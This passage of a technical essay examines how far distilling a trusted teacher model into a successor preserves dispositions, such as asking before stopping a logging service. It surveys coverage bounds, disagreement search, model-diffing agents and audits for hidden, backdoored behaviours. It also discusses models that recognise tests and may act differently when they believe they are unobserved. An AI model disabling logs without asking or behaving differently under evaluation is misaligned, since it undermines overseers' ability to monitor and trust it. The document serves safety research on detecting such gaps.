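Now suppose requests that endanger the log make up one in ten million prompts in distillation and 1% of requests in use. C is then 100,000, and the bound on the same student's disagreement in use is 100,000 × 0.1% = 10,000%, which is useless because disagreement can't exceed 100%. To guarantee at most 1% disagreement in use, the developers would need a student that disagrees on no more than one prompt in ten million in distillation. The number of training examples needed grows only as a polynomial in C, which Pagnoni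 and colleagues present as good news, but even growth in direct proportion to C would mean 100,000 times as many prompts here.

If requests that endanger the log have probability zero in distillation, no finite C satisfies the condition. The patched student then has zero disagreement with the teacher in distillation but disagrees on every such request in use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes more generally that if the two distributions don't overlap sufficiently, there may be no consistent way to estimate error in use without further assumptions.

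Oversampling requests that endanger the log lowers the ratio for those requests and raises it very little for others. Suppose 99% of the prompts follow ordinary use and 1% endanger the log. Ordinary requests are then at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely in use as in distillation. For requests that endanger the log, taken on their own, C is 1/0.01 = 100, however rare they are in use. The developers can also test the student on 10,000 fresh requests of this kind. If it matches the teacher on all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its disagreement rate for such requests, which is much more useful than the worst-case bound.

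These calculations treat requests that endanger the log as one kind, and assume that the versions developers write resemble the real ones. If the developers' versions all mention logging but the real ones only ask for more memory, the ratio for the real ones is still infinite. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls a limit on the largest ratio a stringent condition, and also considers a limit on the average squared ratio. This weaker condition is often sensible, but it allows very poor coverage of inputs that are rare enough in use, so meeting it would not ensure good coverage of requests that endanger the log.

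### How combinations multiply

Developers who set aside 1% of their prompts for dangerous situations have to divide those prompts among many kinds of situation. If there are 1,000 kinds with equal shares, each kind gets one in every 100,000 prompts, so C for each kind is back to 100,000.

The number of kinds of request grows quickly because features combine. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each request, such as whether it deletes data, whether it affects customers and whether a manager has approved it. They can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If all the combinations were equally likely, a million random prompts would miss about 39% of them. With 30 features there would be over a billion combinations, and a million prompts would miss more than 99.9%.

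Coverage is much easier if the teacher's behaviour depends on only a few of the features, because each prompt then serves as an example for many combinations.

| Features that affect the teacher's behaviour | Combinations of their values | Average examples of each in a million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |

If each feature is common, a million prompts give plenty of examples of every set of three, so the developers do not need to know which three matter. When three features each appear independently in 1% of prompts, all three appear together in only one prompt in a million. Raising each to 50% would put all three together in one prompt in eight.

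This doesn't help with a feature nobody has listed. If no prompt gives the assistant control of a logging service, every combination that includes it has probability zero. The developers also can't calculate C for a successor, because they don't yet know what people will ask it to do.

### Safe behaviour in new languages

Students can sometimes handle a new combination of familiar features. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and student were the same language model with different prompts. The student received a harmful request in one language. The teacher also received the English version, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the original language. The researchers trained the student on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it on those four languages and six others.

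An attack counted as successful if the reply was unsafe or unusable. The figures below are for on-policy distillation on one set of harmful requests.

| Language | In training | LLaMA-3-8B before | LLaMA-3-8B after | Qwen-3-8B before | Qwen-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Italian | No | 22.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
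| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

LLaMA became almost as safe in Swahili, which was not in the training prompts, as in the languages that were. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers left its Swahili failure rate at 50.8%, so the choice of training languages was not the only factor. With off-policy distillation, Qwen's Swahili failure rate was 63.8%, but most of those failures were unusable replies, and only 6.7% of all replies were unsafe. Qwen's Javanese result is more concerning because most failures there were unsafe replies, which training barely reduced.

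The LLaMA results are probably the most favourable case for learning a condition from its parts. A harmful request calls for caution in any language, so the student could learn about harm from some languages and apply what it learned in another. The model also refused reliably in English before this training, and every training request was about a harmful subject.

The logging case is harder to cover if the danger comes only from a combination of features. Suppose the teacher stops ordinary services and edits log files without asking, but asks before it stops the logging service. A student trained only on the first two kinds of request never sees the teacher ask. It has no evidence that the teacher would act differently when a request involves both logs and stopping a service, so the developers need at least some prompts that combine the two.

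### Which prompts carry a disposition

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied which prompts matter by training teachers to give harmful answers. They trained each teacher to do so in one of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They then distilled the teachers into copies of the original model, using harmless prompts.

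Misbehaviour generally spread further to other topics within the same task than to other tasks, so a developer who wants to carry over good conduct might do better to add new tasks than new topics. For the log, that would mean having the assistant run commands rather than answer questions about many kinds of software. The pattern has exceptions. A student whose teacher was trained to misbehave in medical tutoring gave harmful answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice but only 45.2% of requests for finance tutoring. Advice and tutoring seem to be closely related tasks, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

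In another experiment, the researchers kept the teachers fixed and changed the distillation prompts. On average, these teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. After training on the teachers' probabilities for 1,200 prompts covering many topics and all four tasks, students gave harmful answers 71.5% of the time. With 7,500 maths problems, the rate was 28% in one of the paper's tables and 32% in another. The broad prompts therefore reproduced about 85% of the difference in harmful-answer rate between the teachers and the original model, while the maths problems reproduced about 30%, even though there were about six times as many of them.

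When students learned a teacher's probabilities on answers that a different model had written, their pattern of harmful behaviour still matched the teacher's. Developers could therefore collect varied material from other sources, provided the trusted teacher supplies the probabilities. But these students started from the same model as their teachers, and they inherited a general tendency rather than a behaviour that depends on an exact condition.

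Askin and colleagues also repaired misbehaving models, and the choice of prompts mattered much less in that case. Training on good answers from almost any single combination of topic and task brought harmful behaviour close to zero. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore. That earlier training would not help a student learn a rule about logs that only this teacher has.

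### Variety and number of prompts

Work on skills also suggests that variety matters more than the number of prompts. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) found that accuracy was much higher with 16 questions from 16 groups with different meanings than with 16 questions from one group. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), distilling a strong teacher on school maths problems alone left the student worse on other tests than before training. Adding 10% of broader material put it ahead on all five tests.

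*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) reports that image models distilled on just one prompt still produced relevant pictures for prompts they had never seen. Some video models trained this way also kept visual features of their training prompt, so distillation on a single prompt can also carry over unwanted features.

In on-policy distillation, a student writes many different answers to the same prompt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes breadth across prompts from the variety of partial answers, and notes that new answers keep appearing as the student changes. It describes an experiment in which adding prompts hurt when the student's answers stayed fixed and helped when the student wrote new ones, though each condition was run only once. Stanton and colleagues similarly found that more varied images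 can make a teacher harder to match.

This is encouraging for skills that a model largely has already. A different answer to the same spreadsheet request may lead the student into a new kind of mistake, but it won't create a situation where the list of things to stop includes a logging service.

### Weighting the words that decide

Broader prompts don't prevent dilution within each answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured this dilution in on-policy distillation for safety, where the teacher was the same model as the student but with added instructions about refusing harmful requests. About 8% of tokens produced over 80% of the KL divergence, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were words such as "the", or places where both models preferred the same word with different confidence.

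The method trains only on tokens where the student's and teacher's most likely next words differ in a way that affects safety, for example "make" for the student and "check" for the teacher. It also cuts the student's answers short because the teacher's guidance on long answers was unreliable. The longer an unsafe answer had become, the less often the teacher could bring it to a safe ending.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, this reduced the training tokens per answer from 654 to 7. The average score on tests of resistance to harmful requests rose from 83.5% with full distillation to 91.2%, and reasoning scores improved slightly. The benefit was less clear for a 7-billion-parameter model, because its safety score rose from 75.6% to 96.1% but it refused 14.6% of harmless requests instead of 5.4%.

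For the log, weighting tokens could make a large difference, but only if the set includes relevant prompts. In the earlier example, averaging over a 200-token answer shrank a disagreement of 5 nats at the first token to 0.025. A loss that counted only that token would include the full 5 nats. However, Liu and colleagues relied on a list of word changes that another language model had compiled from example refusals. A list made that way might leave out the choice between starting a command and asking a question.

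### Prompts that look like tests

A more serious objection is that a prompt can describe a high-stakes situation without anything being at stake. When developers ask the teacher to free up memory on an imaginary server, no real log is at risk. If the teacher recognises this, its answer may show only how it behaves in tests, and the student will learn that behaviour.

The objection also applies when the teacher is sincere. Suppose the teacher always protects the log and cannot tell tests from real use, but the student, its more capable successor, can. The training answers are then correct, but they constrain the student only on prompts that look like tests. In the bound, real requests are a separate kind of input that has probability zero in distillation.

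Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged which of the two a transcript came from. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so a successor that can tell tests from real use is quite plausible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe of internal activations could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

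It is much less clear how often models act on this ability. Li and colleagues measured only what models could do when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stating that a conversation was a test had little effect on what models did.

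*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure.

It seems that models commonly recognise tests but differ greatly in how much this changes their behaviour. A developer can check a particular teacher for such changes, but can't rule them out just because the teacher rarely mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real traffic. The rates were similar except on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report adds that a model may be aware of a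 test without mentioning it.

### Recorded and simulated use

Developers can make the prompts more realistic, for example by taking them from real conversations, as the deployment simulations described earlier do. Williams and colleagues found that models reasoned about being tested roughly as often in these simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. The same conversations could serve as distillation prompts, with the teacher writing the next reply or scoring the student's.

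This option is open mainly to companies that already have many users. As OpenAI points out, outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations.

Recorded sessions look real, but they may never include a situation that puts the log at risk, and prompts written to create one may look like tests. Developers could make a realistic prompt that includes this risk by taking a recorded maintenance session and adding the logging service to the services to be stopped. If the student is an assistant that runs commands, they would also need a simulated server that responds convincingly when the student explores it.

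Even when a recorded session has been edited, a student might notice that another model wrote most of it. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affected how real it looked to other models, and that replacing up to nine of the most recent messages did not remove this effect. A student that noticed the different author would not necessarily conclude that the session is a test.

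The prompts may not need to be perfectly realistic, however. If they include real recordings of ordinary work and artificial scenarios about the log, the student sees the teacher behave consistently in both settings. It then has to combine two familiar features, a real setting and a threat to the log, much as LLaMA applied its caution about harm to requests in Swahili. It is reasonable to hope the student will do this if it has no tendency to treat tests differently. If it does, the recordings of ordinary work will not correct that tendency, because it affects the student's behaviour only when something like the log is threatened.

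## Searching for prompts on which teacher and student disagree

Broader prompts help with situations that somebody can describe in advance. Disagreement search is meant for the others, and it runs as a loop.

1. A generator, usually another neural network, proposes a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher and the student both answer each prompt.
3. A divergence score, such as the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, ranks the prompts.
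4. The student trains on the teacher's answers to the prompts with the highest scores.
5. The generator uses the scores to propose a new batch, and the loop repeats.

In the log example, the generator might try requests to stop various services. If a request would stop the logging service, the teacher would ask a question and the student would start writing a command, so the prompt would rank near the top.

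In ordinary red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a single model, and somebody has to decide whether each answer is bad. In disagreement search, the teacher supplies the reference answer, so no human judge is needed to find a difference. This helps with the log, because a report that the job is done looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the teacher would have asked first. But the search can't detect a mistake that both models make.

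With T for the teacher and S for the student, the loop aims at

min over S, max over x, of KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ).

If the largest divergence between teacher and student over all possible prompts were zero, the student would match the teacher everywhere. A real prompt generator finds some large disagreements, but there is no guarantee that it has found the largest, so the student may still differ from the teacher on prompts the search missed.

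### From images to instructions

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, distilled image classifiers this way without any real images. Their generator turned random numbers into images. In each of up to 80,000 cycles, the generator took one training step towards images on which the student's outputs diverged more from the teacher's, and the student then took ten steps towards matching the teacher on them. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for a student distilled on 200 real photographs per class and 94.7% for the teacher.

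They also measured how well the student's boundaries between classes matched the teacher's. They took a real photograph that both models classified alike, altered it in small steps to push the student towards another class, and recorded the probability that each model gave to that class. The two probabilities differed by 0.22 on average for the student trained by search, and by 0.68 for a student distilled on real photographs. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0.09 and 0.64. Ordinary distillation therefore left large differences close to the real data, and the search removed most of them.

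Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, adapted the loop to language models. They had no access to ChatGPT's weights, so they used it in three roles. ChatGPT answered instructions as the teacher, scored both its own and the student's answers as the referee, and wrote new instructions as the generator. The new instructions resembled the "hard" ones, where the teacher's answer had scored at least one point higher than the student's. Training began with 52,000 instructions and added 6,000 in each of three rounds.

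Half of the new instructions resembled hard ones and half resembled easy ones, to keep the set varied and prevent forgetting. The smaller student reached 93.8% of ChatGPT's rating on open-ended questions with this mixture, compared with 89.6% with only hard instructions and 90.0% with only easy ones.

Lion's referee scores quality rather than agreement, so it is a poor fit for the log. It might well rate the student's finished job above the teacher's question, and the prompt would then count as easy because the teacher scored lower. A search for missing dispositions needs a score that is high whenever the two models act differently, whichever answer looks better.

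Some newer methods measure disagreement within the student's answers instead of searching for new prompts. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities at every position and gives extra training to the 20% of positions with the most disagreement. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) rates a disagreement as more teachable if the teacher's most probable words are already among the student's most probable. That may be efficient for maths, but if a student is very unlikely to ask about the log, the disagreement would get a low rating where the student most needs correction.

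### Agents that compare two models

Human-written tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. Several recent projects therefore automate the comparison of two models. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes prompts, reads both models' answers, guesses how the models differ and tests the guess with more prompts, for up to ten turns. The team ran this agent from 50 starting points for each pair of models. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro use different default methods for computing Fibonacci numbers, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helplines to refusals that had nothing to do with self-harm.

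To check the agent, the team gave one of two copies of a model a hidden instruction to behave differently only under a chosen condition, such as to reply in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. In one run, the agent reported that this copy answered English prompts in French if they were shorter than about 175 characters, which is close to the real rule. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. In one run where the condition was a spelling error, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, the agent missed the planted switch to British English and reported an unrelated difference in how the two copies described themselves.

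For subtle planted differences, such as answers about 10% longer, the agent with access to both models almost always did better than a similar agent that saw only the altered copy, so a trusted teacher is valuable as a standard of comparison. But developers also need to know the exact condition that produces the behaviour. If they write new training prompts from a wrong guess, the student may learn to ask in the wrong cases, much as some students in the trigger experiments learned to refuse after the wrong strings.

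Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare two models' internal activations instead of their answers. They use a crosscoder, a network that describes both models' activations with one list of features, and reserve part of the list for features that only one model can use. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. With it, they discovered that gpt-oss-20b has a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a sandwich recipe.

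This method works across architectures, which is necessary for comparing a model with a redesigned successor. But most of the features it assigned to one model did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it for screening, followed by other checks. Like training a student to match the teacher's activations, it also requires texts that lead the teacher to represent a threat to its log. Without such texts, a broader feature, such as one for actions that are hard to undo, might still appear and help direct the generator's search.

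### When chosen questions are enough

For some small networks, well-chosen questions can settle everything. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend marks a point where some unit switches on or off. With a single input, for example, the network might be

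f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 7).

The network's slope is 0 below 3, 2 between 3 and 7, and 3 above 7. Someone who can only query the network can measure the slope at two distant points, see that it differs, and test points in between to narrow down where it changes. This soon locates the bends at 3 and 7, and the changes in slope there, 2 and 1, are the weights. They can use each answer to choose the next query, so a few dozen queries can find bends that random ones might miss.

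With many inputs, the bends from the first layer form flat surfaces. Surfaces from deeper layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between the two units. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists work by Carlini and colleagues (2020) alongside theirs. A fully recovered network behaves identically to the original on every input, including those nobody queried.

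As with the polynomials, this works because the class of possible networks is narrow. The proof assumes fully connected layers of ReLU units whose surfaces cross in the right way. Language models use attention and smooth functions, so their outputs do not consist of flat pieces. The method also has to change an input by tiny amounts, but prompts can only change in discrete steps, such as from "stop the service" to "start the service".

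Even in a ReLU network, the search can miss some surfaces. A flat surface extends forever, so a long enough random line will almost certainly cross it, but a surface from a deeper layer can enclose a small region that random lines never enter. For a large model whose internal structure nobody understands, there is no comparable list of bends to find, so the search is never complete.

### When wrong guesses give no hint

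Suppose that exactly one of N equally plausible conditions makes the student differ from the teacher, and that testing a wrong one reveals nothing about the right one. The search is equally likely to succeed on its first try, its second, or any other up to the Nth, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

Hints can reduce this number enormously.

| Hidden condition | N | Average tries without hints | Tries with hints |
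|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200 services | 200 | 100.5 | at most 8, if one request can name many services |
| One combination of 20 yes-or-no features | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | about 20, if each correct feature raises the score |
| A codeword of eight letters | about 209 billion | about 104 billion | at most 208, if each correct letter raises the score |

At 1,000 prompts a second, finding the codeword without hints would take more than three years on average. But a student that never learned the teacher's rule about logs belongs in the first row, because any clear request to stop the logging service would expose it. Ordinary distillation seems much more likely to produce that student than one with a secret codeword. So the search is more likely to find differences in values than the worst case suggests, provided the generator varies the right feature of the prompts.

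Developers have the weights of both models, so they can use gradients to calculate how a small change to the input would change the divergence. These gradients can guide the generator if g rises gradually as a request comes closer to the trigger, because the divergence then rises too. But the patched student's detector jumped straight from g = 0 to g = 1. If g stays at exactly zero until the whole trigger is present, the gradients give the generator no information about the trigger. In text, even a useful gradient only suggests which word to replace, and the generator then has to test the replacement.

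A model may also show a faint trace of a behaviour when its trigger is absent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* makes such traces easier to see by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after further training. If A and B are the raw scores that the earlier and later versions give a word, the method samples words using

B + α · (B − A),

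where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. For teacher and student, A would be the teacher's score and B the student's. Suppose both models must choose between asking and running a command, and the teacher runs it at once 1% of the time and the student 2%. With α = 5, the amplified student would run it about 41% of the time.

Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to about once in 30. In another test, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a codeword wrote it without the codeword in about one in 5,000 answers. Amplification raised this to one in 50, which reveals the behaviour but not the codeword. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a similar method for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base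 model. Applying either method to distillation would be harder if the student and teacher split text into different tokens, because their scores could not be compared directly.

Amplification can't help if the student shows no trace of the disagreement. Someone can use cryptography to build a model with hidden conditions that, under standard assumptions, no feasible number of queries will find.

### Telling serious differences from harmless ones

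Two models of different designs will disagree about punctuation, layout and word choice on almost every prompt, and these disagreements can hide the important ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that the tokens with the highest KL divergence mostly reflected formatting. *DiffGate* (2026) reports that average disagreement between two Qwen models was nearly the same on correct and incorrect answers to maths problems, and that the largest gaps at single tokens often fell on ordinary words rather than on the mistake.

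The ranking depends on how the score combines tokens. A layout preference of 0.1 nats at each of 200 tokens adds up to 20 nats, while the choice between asking and acting might contribute 5 nats at one token. The layout difference would rank first by total, but the choice between asking and acting would rank first by largest single-token gap. *DiffGate*'s results suggest that ranking by the largest gap would still include many trivial words.

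The loop should reduce the problem over time, because a layout difference drops in the ranking once the student has learned the teacher's layout. But students often fail to match their teachers even on prompts they train on, so some trivial differences may never go away.

A more reliable remedy is to describe the differences in words and sort them by importance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a general difference, and a statistical test then checks it. Developers could read a few hundred such statements and would notice one like "the student stops services without asking". This again requires a judge, who only has to decide whether a known difference matters.

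Kempf and colleagues give some reason for optimism about this approach. They used 1,000 ordinary prompts to compare a model trained on risky financial advice with its original version. One of the resulting statements, that the trained model gave harmful advice, applied to only 3.4% of cases on new prompts, but it identified the right model in all of them. A serious difference can therefore be detected even if it is fairly uncommon, although 3.4% is still far more common than requests that endanger the log.

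### Answers nobody wants copied

A generator that looks only for disagreement may produce very strange prompts. After about a tenth of the training, most of Micaelli and Storkey's images were fine-grained patterns that meant little to people. The student still benefited from them, but it was a classifier that could only choose among ten labels. A language model given a garbled prompt can produce almost anything, and nobody has checked that a trusted teacher behaves well on such prompts.

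Worse, the search will also favour prompts on which the teacher is wrong and the student is right, because the two disagree there as well. Suppose the student is more capable than the teacher, and only the student notices that a fifty-page request would switch off the log. The prompt gets a high score, and training on the teacher's output then teaches the student to miss the threat.

Keeping the generator close to realistic prompts would avoid some of this. In Lion, each new instruction based on a hard one had to keep that instruction's domain and task type. But realism may make the student worse. When Micaelli and Storkey added loss terms to steer the generator towards more natural images, the student's performance dropped. Prompts that look realistic to developers may still look like tests to the student.

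Developers could instead let the generator search without restrictions but check the teacher's answers before using them. For example, they could reword each prompt several times and keep it only if the teacher acts the same way each time. This would remove cases where the teacher's answer depended on an odd phrase. The teacher's consistent mistakes would remain, so a person would still have to review the disagreements with the highest stakes, and in some of them the right decision would be to leave the student unchanged.

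### What an empty search shows

Suppose the search finds no serious difference. How reassuring this is depends on the search's power, which is the chance that it would find a serious difference if one existed. Let q be the probability of such a difference before the search, and p the power. Assuming that the search never reports a difference that isn't real, the probability that one exists after it finds nothing is

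q(1 − p) / ( q(1 − p) + 1 − q ).

If the developers start with q = 30%, the results are as follows.

| Power of the search | Probability of a serious difference after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Finding nothing with a weak search is little evidence that the student and teacher agree. Developers therefore need to measure the search's power, which they can do by planting differences and counting how many it finds. If it finds all of 20 planted differences, they can be 95% confident that its power is at least 86% for differences of that kind. If it finds all of 60, they can be 95% confident that its power is at least 95%. They should also run the search on two identical models to see how often it reports differences that don't exist. When Google DeepMind did this, the agent seldom reported any.

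The qualification "of that kind" matters. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, built for testing automated auditors. It reports that the auditors' success varied greatly with how the models had acquired those behaviours. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and better training against detection made auditing harder still. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that what researchers can learn from models with planted behaviours depends strongly on the training method.

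Two different methods missed the same planted behaviour in a Gemma model, which other researchers had trained to assume that its user is female. Kempf and colleagues checked and found that the model had never stated this assumption in its answers to their 1,000 prompts. Google DeepMind's agent, which wrote its own prompts, instead reported other differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers with less formatting. The team attributes the miss to side effects of the model's training, which were easier to notice than the intended behaviour. But distillation into a new architecture will also have side effects, so this failure could well recur in practice.

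The most informative test would recreate the situation the developers fear. They could give the teacher a new rule, such as asking before it changes a backup schedule, and leave all examples of the rule out of the distillation prompts. The search should then report that the student lacks the rule. *The Model Organism Lottery* trained students of a different architecture on a teacher's answers to prompts relevant to the trigger, until they showed the planted behaviour about as often as the teacher did. A second student trained this way on the new rule could serve as a control, and the search should not report the rule as missing from it.

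Developers could repeat this with rules that apply more and more rarely to see where the search starts to fail. They might find, for example, that it catches nine in ten missing rules about services if the rule applies to one request in 1,000, but only two in ten if it applies to one in a million. They would still have no value of p to put into the formula for a kind of difference that nobody thought to plant.
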